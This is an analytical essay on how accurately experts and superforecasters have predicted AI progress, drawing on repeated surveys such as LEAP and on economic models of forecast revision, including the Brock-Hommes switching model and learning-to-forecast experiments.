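Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. But at the low end of a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is more like going from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%, so extrapolating in percentage points produces forecasts that are far too low just as a score starts to climb.

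Forecasters were furthest off on research mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. LEAP's expert panel was closer. *Wave 2* (2025), a report on 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, gives a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Todd had given 7% by December 2027. These forecasters thought the result was unlikely but well within the range of possibility. The researchers' date of 2054 makes their error look larger, but a median doesn't show how likely they thought an earlier solution was.

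Revenue again grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also underestimated the use of AI at work. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

AI has also quickly become better at forecasting. In February 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave a median date of 2028 for AI beating them on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting accuracy. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes the published summary of that survey for leaving out important qualifications. By July, AI models had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models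 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. They had not yet beaten them, but they reached parity well before any group expected AI to win.

Todd's claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress is fair for mathematics, coding and revenue over this period, but it is weaker evidence that forecasters are generally too cautious. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problem all depend on the same kind of reasoning, so underestimating reasoning models could explain all three misses. The other three of Todd's five formal forecasts are inside Todd's intervals or on course to be.

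### Right, or too fast

Some forecasters expected too much even on benchmarks. AI Digest's respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified by seven points. *AI 2027* missed by more. It predicted the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) how fast events were moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 0.65 in February 2026, which they raised to about 0.75 in July as more data came in. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 0.58 to 0.66, while averaging over individual predictions gave 0.75 to 0.84. OpenAI's valuation and AI's effect on the speed of software research were behind schedule, and revenue was slightly ahead. Todd notes that by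 September 2026 revenue was far ahead, with Anthropic earning around $65 billion a year compared with the $38 billion the scenario gave the leading company.

*AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors considered the single most likely, but their median dates were later. A pace below 1 therefore does not necessarily mean that events are moving slower than their median forecast.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who built the 2020 timeline model, expected METR's 50% time horizon to grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within two months, Cotra described the January software forecasts as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Cotra had also named ten tasks outside software, giving AI about an 80% chance of completing each of five in 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. If those probabilities were right, AI should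 complete about five of the ten by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2).

Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that by 13 August AI had clearly reached two of the milestones, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. Two more were arguable: making a simple story game, and producing a research paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal. For the paper, AI had found the proofs, but people doubted that it could write them up well enough. AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judges that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, mostly because of mathematics. The count alone, two to four milestones with four and a half months left, fits the original probabilities quite well.

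Company leaders have often expected AI to change the workplace sooner than it did. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. In April, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, predicted that AI "employees" with their own company accounts would appear within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be Tearing Through the Business World* (2026) calls both predictions failures. Its evidence on coding is weak because it cites studies of whether AI tools slow programmers down, which don't measure how much code AI writes. Todd judges the leaders less harshly, finding that what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

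Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned in June 2025 that whole categories of job could disappear. In 2026 he admitted that he had expected more entry-level office jobs to have gone by then, as The Decoder reports in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Wolfe suggests that the earlier warnings may have been hype, and the later statements an attempt not to alarm people. OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, the Yale Budget Lab found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI, and Todd, along with most forecasters, had correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

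Since 2022, experts' AI forecasts have mostly been too low on mathematics and revenue, closer on other benchmarks, and in several cases too high on jobs and public attention. Experts in the 2022 tournament also overestimated carbon capture. They expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### What short-range accuracy reveals about timelines

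Epoch AI tested whether people who expected high-level machine intelligence sooner had also made better predictions about AI in 2025, which would be a reason to trust their dates. It split AI Digest's respondents into those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the early group's average score was −0.014 and the later group's was 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

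People with early timelines tended to expect higher benchmark scores than people with later timelines. But neither group was more accurate overall in 2025, because some scores were above the median forecast and one was below it. The comparison covers only one year, and one group might have done better in a year of faster or slower progress.

Many people with late timelines also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much progress towards AGI they think a high benchmark score shows. If both gave a score the same probability beforehand, seeing that score doesn't help determine which of them is right about AGI.

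The AI Futures Project notes that the respondents' accuracy on benchmarks, taken with their median date, "would naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. But Epoch AI found that respondents with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, and the same reasoning applied to them would point to a later date.

Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the questions that had closed and estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes.

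Questions on which the two camps disagree would be more useful. Revenue, employment and AI's effect on the speed of research are better candidates than test scores, because people with late timelines often accept that scores will rise but doubt that this will lead to much else. One tournament question more directly about AGI is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. If he does, the odds that the experts had the better view should rise ninefold, but if he doesn't, the odds should move towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (99% ÷ 91%).

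## How the same experts changed their answers when asked again

Experts who had underestimated AI in mathematics and coding had a reason to revise their longer-range forecasts too. To see whether they did, researchers need a matched panel, which asks the same people again. Two such panels exist for AI. One compares answers from 2016 and 2019, and the other started in 2025.

### Forty-nine researchers, three years apart

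Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, went back to the 352 AI researchers who had answered a 2016 survey. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their own earlier forecasts of HLMI. Each of the 49 got the 2016 question again, with the same definition and wording. Their combined forecast moved later:

| | 2016 answers | 2019 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2037 | 2042 |
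| 50% chance by | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% chance by | 2105 | 2134 |
| Chance by 2050 | 31% | 18% |

The passing of time explains almost none of this. On the 2016 curve, HLMI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2025, so three years without it ruled out very little. But with only 49 people, the shift could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues calculated that random variation would produce a gap this large about 10% of the time even if opinions had not changed.

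The shift also came almost entirely from fewer than half of the panel. Among the 27 people who gave dates, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, moving the date from 2063 to 2059. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years dropped from 22% to 10%, even though that 40-year period ended three years later in the second survey. Chance alone would produce a change this large about 2.6% of the time. Researchers who run two tests usually want a figure below 2.5% to call either result significant, so even this drop is borderline.

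Each person saw the same wording both times, so the wording did not cause the drop, though it may have magnified the drop. In 2016, at least half of the 22 gave HLMI a 22% chance or less of arriving within 40 years. Their 50% dates therefore come from extending a fitted curve well past the last year in the question, where a modest fall in the stated chances can move the date decades later. Simple averages can mislead too. Among the 27 who gave dates, the mean wait for a 50% chance fell from 453 years to 125 because a few people had named enormous numbers in 2016.

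### Why milestones and HLMI moved differently

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample of 296 researchers in 2019. The median date these researchers gave for human-level AI was 2060, almost the same as the 2058 the team's method gives for all 2016 respondents. The fresh sample was asked about a somewhat easier target, since machines only had to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

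However, the experts' dates for some specific milestones moved much earlier. The year by which they gave an even chance of an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller went from 2059 to 2034. For matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, it went from 2060 to 2031. The dates moved earlier even though the 2019 test was stricter, requiring that somebody had achieved the milestone and made it public. In 2016, it only had to be feasible for a leading lab within a year.

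Zhang and colleagues report that 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier, but that count depends on how they combined the answers. They took the median of each parameter of the respondents' fitted curves, whereas the 2016 survey averaged everyone's probabilities. Their own tables show that only 7 of 18 moved earlier under the 2016 method. The bestseller and Putnam competition milestones still moved about 15 and 18 years earlier, so researchers probably became more optimistic about writing and mathematics, but the evidence for a general shift is weak.

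The matched panel and the fresh sample contain different people, so their results do not contradict each other. Only one matched researcher had forecast the bestseller milestone in both years, and that person moved the date from 2066 to 2086. Matched researchers who gave dates also tended to move their milestones later, although the stricter test could explain that.

The fresh sample expected AI to write a bestseller 25 years sooner than the 2016 respondents had, but expected human-level AI no sooner. One possible reason is that human-level AI depends on the tasks machines will master last. A researcher impressed by the language models of 2018 and 2019 could bring forward the date for novels without changing their mind about plumbing or surgery. But in 2016 researchers had put the bestseller at about the same date as human-level AI, as if it were among the last tasks machines would master.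 If that was their reasoning, the date for human-level AI should have moved earlier too, unless researchers had since thought of a harder task.

In the 2019 sample, researchers who expected milestones early were no more likely than others to expect human-level AI early. The two forecasts would normally be related if researchers had based their date for human-level AI on progress on particular tasks, so many probably never connected the two questions.

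Progress on the milestones had given researchers little reason to shorten their timelines. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be met by January 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two: beating top players at poker in 2019 and beating professional testers at Atari games in 2020. They add that language models may already have been able to meet others, such as writing a good history essay, but had not been tested.

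### The thirteen-year shift of 2023

The next surveys showed the opposite pattern. Between summer 2022 and October 2023, the median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, while Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Of those dates, 21 moved earlier and 11 later. Part of the difference arises because respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates could not move thirteen years earlier. But respondents still brought HLMI forward by much more than their forecasts for particular tasks seem to imply.

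This change was much faster than the previous one. From 2016 to 2022, the same survey's HLMI date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. (Zhang and colleagues give 2058 for the 2016 survey because they combined the same answers differently.) ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and many respondents may have changed their minds after using it.

But the survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, so at least 73% of the 2023 group had not answered the year before. Grace and colleagues found that the difference between the two years' forecasts was far too large to be due to sampling chance, at least among respondents who gave dates. Many individuals had probably revised their forecasts, since both groups were researchers publishing at leading conferences and the surveys were only about fifteen months apart. The size of the typical revision is much less certain, because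 in 2019 the fresh sample suggested a shift of two years while the matched panel suggested fourteen.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, known as LEAP, avoids this problem by keeping the same members. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and sends them new questions roughly every month. Panellists give probabilities or ranges and explain their reasoning in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

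In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question from its opening survey for the first time. It asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer and forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists gave a probability for each level, from which the institute calculated an expected level for each person. Averaged over the people who answered both times, the results were:

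| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of the 264 matched experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Because people moved in both directions, the averages understate how much individuals changed their answers. The 74% figure also makes the answers seem steadier than they were, because someone who went from expecting AI to be like the credit card to expecting it to be like electricity would count as staying within one level.

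Superforecasters started lower and moved further, which cut the gap between them and the experts from 0.36 to 0.17. They may have learned of evidence the experts already knew. They may also have read the experts' earlier answers, which the institute had published in the meantime.

These revisions concern AI's impact, and someone can expect more impact by 2040 without expecting AGI any sooner. The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, comes from the same spring survey, and the institute reports no earlier answer to compare it with.

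The next two surveys asked new questions and did not report changes in the same experts' answers, but they show how panellists expect their views to depend on the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

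Later revisions can be checked directly against these answers. If progress is rapid, panellists asked again in 2030 should give figures close to 10% and 95 years, unless other news has changed their minds. Any who had barely moved from their overall estimates would be under-reacting, judged by their own earlier answers.

### Questions about what the panel will say

Some LEAP questions ask panellists to predict the panel's answers. One describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asks what percentage of panellists will choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that this is a different claim.

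Suppose, changing titotal's example slightly, that a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to. They should therefore expect an overall share of 23% × 90% + 77% × 20%, or about 36%. According to titotal, the institute scores answers by their squared error, so this panellist's best answer is 36%, even though their own probability is 23%.

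Such a question can also hide disagreement. Suppose a second panellist is 80% sure of rapid progress but thinks colleagues are slow to recognise it, and so expects only 40% of them to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. This panellist should answer 80% × 40% + 20% × 10% = 34%. Two people with almost opposite views of AI would then give nearly the same answer. The scoring rewards panellists for setting aside their own opinion when they expect their colleagues to disagree, although it does not directly reward agreement with today's majority, because answers are scored against the panel of 2030.

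It is also unclear whether everyone answered the question as written. The scenario description is more than three pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question.

In its corrected report, the institute says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so the institute can score a forecast of "rapid progress" only against somebody's verdict. Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, also argued that even a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can give an informative forecast of what everyone else will say. He added that the dispute had no large effect on the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions.

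titotal accepted that the other findings stand, but replied that one number cannot reveal both what panellists think about AI and what they think about one another. The better design, in titotal's view, is to ask for each panellist's own probability and then add a question that can be scored. This would cost little and would solve the problem.

The issue matters for future revisions because the AGI question also depends on when most panellists will agree that AGI has arrived. A panellist who expects AGI in 2032 but thinks colleagues will take three years to recognise it should answer 2035. If that panellist later answers 2033, they may have changed their mind about AI, or only about how soon their colleagues will recognise AGI.

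### Testing whether revisions are too small

Economists have a standard way to check whether forecasters move far enough. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko set it out in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). They collected forecasts that people had made and then revised before the outcome was known, and fitted the equation

error = a + b × revision

The revision is the latest forecast minus the earlier one, and the error is the outcome minus the latest forecast. The constant a measures any general tendency to forecast too low or too high. Suppose forecasters raise their prediction for a benchmark from 40% to 50%, and the score turns out to be 55%. The revision is +10 and the error is +5, so they moved in the right direction but not far enough. The coefficient b is positive if forecasters regularly under-react like this, negative if they regularly overshoot,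 and zero if the size of a revision does not help predict the error that follows.

For average forecasts of American inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at about 1.2. When professional forecasters raised their average prediction by one percentage point, inflation typically turned out 1.2 points above the new forecast. The average can appear to under-react this seriously even if no individual forecaster reacted too little.

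To see why, suppose everyone starts out expecting a benchmark score of 50%, and the true score will be 60%. Each forecaster gets a different private hint, such as a conversation with someone at an AI company. The hints scatter around 60%, but each is so unreliable that a sensible forecaster moves only halfway towards it. A forecaster whose hint is 70% goes to 60%, and one whose hint is 50% stays at 50%. The average forecast rises to 55%, five points short. Everyone made the best use of what they knew, but the average still under-reacts, with b = 5 ÷ 5 = 1. If the forecasters had pooled their hints, the errors would have cancelled out and they could have moved all the way to 60%.

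If everyone over-reacts by moving 70% of the way to their hint, the average rises to 57%, which is still three points too low, so b for the average is 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.4. Over many such questions, a hint ten points above an individual's starting forecast justifies a rise of five points, but these forecasters go up by seven. They overshoot by two points for every seven they move, so b for individuals is negative, at about −0.3.

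In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer found this combination in professional forecasts of quantities such as growth, inflation and interest rates. For most of these quantities, the average forecast under-reacted to new information while individual forecasters over-reacted. The median AI forecast could therefore move slowly even if individuals over-react. But the explanation depends on forecasters having different information. If AI forecasters all react to the same published test scores, they have little private evidence, and a slow-moving average would more likely mean that individuals are slow to update too.

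### Which AI forecasts could be tested

The existing AI data include apparent examples of both under-reaction and over-reaction. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would beat professional testers at every Atari game by late 2033. Respondents in a fresh sample in 2019 put the date at 2024, and it happened in March 2020. The forecast had moved nine years earlier but was still four years too late, which looks like under-reaction. The AI Digest respondents who forecast too high a FrontierMath score after OpenAI announced o3 seem to have over-reacted. However, both examples compare different groups of people, and two cases are far too few to estimate b anyway.

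A proper test needs the same people to forecast the same outcome at least twice before it is known, on many questions. LEAP could easily provide this. In spring, the institute asked about METR's time horizon at the end of 2026. If it repeated the question before the year ended, it could measure how much each person revised their forecast and, soon afterwards, how far off they were. Metaculus is another possible source, because its users can update their forecasts as often as they like and many of its AI questions close within a year or two.

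The questions would also have to cover several years. In a single year of fast progress, forecasters might raise their predictions for mathematics and coding and still end up too low, while their unchanged predictions for employment turned out to be right. The equation would then give a positive b, even if the forecasters had reacted sensibly and AI had sped up again after their last answer.

Random variation in people's answers causes the opposite mistake. If carelessness makes a panellist's latest answer five points too high, it raises the revision by five points and lowers the error by five. That pushes b below zero, which looks like over-reaction to evidence. Averaging over many panellists removes most of this effect, so AI data would probably show a lower b for individuals than for the average even if nobody over-reacted.

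Predicted dates for HLMI or AGI cannot go into the equation, because nobody knows the error until the event happens. Scoring the forecasts whose dates have passed would not help, because the only known errors would come from people who expected HLMI too soon. If HLMI has not arrived by 2035, for example, a forecaster who was certain of 2030 will have been wrong, but one who said 2060 cannot yet be scored.

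In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), William Nordhaus proposed a version of the test that doesn't require knowing the outcome. It compares each revision with the next one. Forecasters who under-react to news tend to keep revising in the same direction, while those who over-react tend to reverse themselves. For AI, the test would have to use probabilities for a fixed year, or expected values like the 2040 impact score, because median dates drift later even for a perfect Bayesian. It also requires three answers from each person, and LEAP has two.

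Careless answers would also distort this test, because one accidentally high answer creates a rise followed by a fall. The institute could measure the problem by asking some panellists the same question twice within a week, when little has happened to change their minds.

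## A model in which forecasters switch rules according to recent accuracy

Tests for under-reaction and over-reaction measure how far forecasters moved, but they don't explain how forecasters arrive at a forecast. Forecasters may use simple rules, such as the naive rule and the trend rule, and switch when another rule has recently been more accurate. The economists William Brock and Cars Hommes developed models of this kind in the 1990s to explain why prices can swing widely without an outside cause.

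### From farm prices to forecasting rules

*A Rational Route to Randomness* (1997) models producers, such as pig farmers, who must decide how much to supply before they know the price. Each farmer can either assume that the last price will persist, which costs nothing, or pay for a perfect forecast. Everyone can see how much profit each method made in the latest season, and the more profitable method attracts more farmers. Hommes (2005) sets out the details in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*.

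While the price is steady, the free forecast works as well as the perfect one, so most farmers use it. But this can make the price unstable. Farmers who expect a high price to last produce too much, which drives the price down, and then they produce too little. If everyone uses the free forecast and supply responds twice as strongly to price as demand does, a price $1 above its balanced level leads to one $2 below it, and then to one $4 above it. The profit a farmer loses by using the free forecast is proportional to its squared error, so the growing swings eventually make the perfect forecast worth the fee. Enough farmers then buy it to steady the price, after which they go back to the free one. If farmers respond very strongly to differences in profit, the price moves irregularly and never settles.

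*Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model* (Brock and Hommes, 1998) applied the idea to financial markets. Some traders in the model expect a share price to return to the value its dividends justify, while others extrapolate its recent movements.

*Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) presents a later version of the model that is easier to apply to AI forecasters, because all its rules are free and are scored on accuracy. Nobody sells a perfect forecast of AI progress, and most people who forecast it don't earn a profit each season.

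### The switching formula

With only two rules, the model works as follows. Let x(t) be the latest reading of some measure and x(t−1) the reading before it. The rules forecast the next reading:

naive forecast = x(t)

trend forecast = x(t) + g × [x(t) − x(t−1)]

The number g sets how much of the latest change people expect to see again. With g = 1 they expect an equal change, and with g = 0.5 they expect half of it. With g = 0 the trend rule becomes the naive rule.

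When the next reading arrives, each rule gets a new score:

new score = −(error)² + m × old score

Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The memory parameter m, between 0 and 1, sets how much past errors count. If m is 0, only the latest error counts. If m is 0.5, an error counts half as much after one period and a quarter as much after two, so over a long record the last four errors carry about 94% of the weight.

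The scores determine how many forecasters use each rule:

share using a rule = exp(b × its score) ÷ the sum of exp(b × score) over all rules

Here exp(y) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power y. The number b is the intensity of choice, which measures how strongly forecasters respond to differences in accuracy. If b is 0, half the forecasters use each rule, however inaccurate it has been. As b grows, almost all forecasters move to the rule with the better score. For a given b, the split depends only on the gap between the two scores. If b is 2 and the trend rule's score is better by 1, its users outnumber the naive rule's by exp(2) to 1, or about 7.4 to 1.

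The size of b depends on the units of measurement. Halving the unit would double every error and quadruple every squared error, so b would have to be a quarter as large to describe the same behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose forecasters track AI's time horizon, measured in doublings from one hour, and the readings are 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 3.8, which correspond to 1, 2, 4, 4.6 and 14 hours. Let g = 1, m = 0.5 and b = 2, and let both scores start at zero. The trend rule needs two readings, so its first forecast is for the third.

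| New reading | Naive forecast | Trend forecast | Naive score | Trend score | Share using trend rule | Trend rule's wait to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 88% | 8 periods |
| 2.2 | 2 | 3 | −0.54 | −0.64 | 45% | 39 periods |
| 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | −2.83 | −2.28 | 75% | 3.9 periods |

When the reading of 2.2 arrives, the trend forecast is 0.8 too high and the naive forecast is 0.2 too low. The trend rule's score becomes −0.64. The naive rule's score becomes −0.54, which is −0.04 for its latest error plus half of its old score of −1. This lead is small, but it is enough that most forecasters use the naive rule. The next reading, 3.8, is far above both forecasts, but the trend rule misses by slightly less and many forecasters return to it. In this model, a rule can gain users after a bad forecast if the other rule did worse.

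The last column extends the trend rule to a distant target, a horizon of 10 doublings (1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work). With g = 1, the rule repeats the latest change in every future period. After the reading of 2, the remaining 8 doublings take 8 periods at one doubling each. After 2.2, the remaining 7.8 doublings take 39 periods at 0.2 each. After 3.8, the remaining 6.2 doublings take about 4 periods at 1.6 each.

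Under the naive rule, the horizon will never reach 10. The median forecaster in this group would therefore change their forecast from 8 periods to "never", and then to about 4.

Most of the swing comes from the trend rule rather than from people switching rules. If the shares stayed fixed after each reading, the group's average forecast would reach 10 in 9 periods from the first reading, 87 from the second and 5 from the third. Between the first two readings in the table, the latest change shrank to a fifth of its previous size, while switching only halved the number of people extrapolating it. A forecaster who measured the trend over the whole record would have expected to wait 8 periods at the first reading, 10.6 at the second and 6.5 at the third.

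Measurement error could easily cause such a swing. The second trend forecast was 8 hours and the reading was 4.6 hours. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's real estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

Forecasts of distant dates are also very sensitive to g. After the reading of 2, someone using g = 1.3 expects each change to be 30% larger than the last, so their forecast reaches 10 in 4 periods instead of 8. Someone using g = 0.4 expects progress to fade, and their forecast never exceeds 2.7. Their forecasts for the next reading would be 3.3 and 2.4, and a single noisy result might not be enough to distinguish between them.

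### Learning-to-forecast experiments

Economists test whether people behave this way with learning-to-forecast experiments, which Hommes surveys in *The Heterogeneous Expectations Hypothesis*. Participants repeatedly forecast a price that depends on their own forecasts. Anufriev and Hommes fitted the switching model to 20 sessions that Hommes and others had already run. Each session had six participants, who acted as advisers to pension funds and forecast a share price for 50 periods. They saw past prices but not one another's forecasts, and earned more for more accurate forecasts.

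In the simplest version, a computer added the dividend of 3 and a small random shock to the average forecast, then divided by 1.05 to get the price. The dividends justified a price of 60, since (60 + 3) ÷ 1.05 = 60. But if everyone expected 70, the price would be about 69.5, so a shared mistake would look almost correct.

Participants had enough information to work out the value of 60, but they mostly followed recent prices. Seven groups faced identical conditions, including a computerised trader that pulled the price gently towards 60. In two groups the price approached 60 steadily, in two it swung up and down throughout, and in two the early swings faded. In the seventh it suddenly dropped, probably because someone typed 5.25 instead of 55.25.

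In the first experiment, simple rules based on the last price, its last change and the participant's own last forecast described the forecasts of 63 of the 84 participants well. Estimates of g ranged from 0.4 to 1.3. Some participants visibly switched rules. One used the naive rule until period 24 and then extrapolated the trend, but went back to the naive rule around expected turning points. Another kept extrapolating strongly despite very large errors and changed only in the last four periods.

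Forecasts within each group also became very similar, although participants couldn't see one another's forecasts. They were reacting to the same prices, so close agreement alone doesn't show that people copied one another.

Anufriev and Hommes gave their model four rules: a weak trend rule (g = 0.4), a strong one (g = 1.3), one that moved part of the way from the previous forecast to the last price, and one that combined the latest change with the long-run average price. They also added inertia, so that only some people reconsidered their rule in each period. They had chosen standard settings by trial and error on three of the sessions: b = 0.4, m = 0.7, and 90% of people keeping their rule each time. With those settings, the average squared errors for four other sessions were:

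| What the price did | Naive rule alone | Best single rule | Fixed mix of the four rules | Switching model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approached 60 steadily | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Swung throughout | 2.45 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Swung, then calmed | 141 | 66 | 68 | 41 |
| Rose in a long bubble, then crashed | 15,896 | 2,909 | 7,460 | 2,931 |

The comparison with the fixed mix is the most informative because it separates the effect of switching from the effect of having several rules. Switching cut the error by more than half when prices swung throughout and by about 40% when they calmed down. A single rule did better than switching in the steady market, and the strong trend rule alone did as well as switching in the bubble.

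When Anufriev and Hommes chose the best settings for each session separately, the switching model fit the data better than any single rule in 19 of the 20 sessions. Because three adjustable numbers help any model fit past data, they also fitted the switching model to part of each session and used it to forecast the periods that followed. It was more accurate than a standard statistical model one and two periods ahead in almost all sessions. It was less reliable further ahead because a small error in the timing of a swing grew. In one market that kept swinging, its forecast five periods ahead was off by 3.2, compared with 0.2 for the statistical model.

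### Limits of the laboratory evidence

The best settings varied greatly between sessions. In the seven that Anufriev and Hommes report in detail, b ranged from 0.13 to 10, the highest value they tried, and m from 0.05 to 0.96. Inertia matters just as much. If 90% of the forecasters in the worked example had kept their rule after each reading, and half had started with each rule, the trend rule's share would have been 54%, then 53%, then 55%, instead of 88%, 45% and 75%. Because the model allows such different behaviour, it must be fitted to the people it describes before it can predict much about them.

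*A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model* (Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra, 2018) tested the choice between methods more directly. In groups of ten, 80 students chose repeatedly between two investments, seeing only past profits. One investment did better in a calm market but made the market unstable if too many people chose it. The other did better in a turbulent market and calmed it. The stabilising investment had a high cost in one version of the experiment and almost none in the other.

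As the model predicts, the high-cost markets at first went through repeated booms and crashes, but this pattern disappeared after about 20 periods. The students had become less responsive to past profits. The estimate of b was 0.12 in the high-cost markets and 5.71 in the low-cost ones, even though typical profit differences were similar. So b varies with the setting, and researchers can't measure it in one and use it in another. People may respond less to recent accuracy when results are erratic. If so, a model with a constant b would predict too much switching at those times.

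In most of these experiments, forecasts also help determine the outcome. If a group adopts the trend rule, the price starts to trend and the rule becomes more accurate. *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets* (Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse, 2011) discusses experiments in which prices settled when higher forecasts pushed them down, but not when higher forecasts pushed them up. Forecasting a higher test score for an AI model does not raise the score, although optimistic forecasts might eventually attract more investment. Experts following AI results therefore lack the feedback that kept many laboratory groups on the same rule.

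People may instead keep one rule and adjust it. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (Pei, 2025) analysed 41,490 predictions by 801 participants in 18 of these experiments. It proposes that people move each forecast part of the way towards the latest result, and change the size of that move only when an error exceeds what they will tolerate. This rule described the participants' predictions better than two similar rules without the tolerance. Pei did not test it directly against the switching model, so the data could fit both.

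Pei found no sign of the same habit among professional economic forecasters, who reacted in the opposite way for 10 of the 21 economic variables. The students had to make 50 forecasts in two hours, while the professionals had expertise, computer models and more time. The student experiments are weak evidence about AI experts, who have more in common with the professionals when they revise a published timeline.

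The participants in Anufriev and Hommes's sessions forecast only two periods ahead. In an experiment with longer horizons, Evans (2022) found that people disagreed more about the distant future, and that this disagreement kept them from converging on a wrong price. A group that agrees about next year's benchmark scores could similarly disagree about AGI.

### Weighing theories or replacing them

A Bayesian could consider the same two rules without ever choosing between them. Suppose a forecaster thinks either the naive or the trend rule describes AI progress, and expects errors around the right one to follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The probability of an error is then proportional to exp(−error² ÷ 2s²). Multiplying these probabilities over all the results adds up the squared errors, so the evidence for each rule is proportional to

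exp(−sum of squared errors ÷ 2s²)

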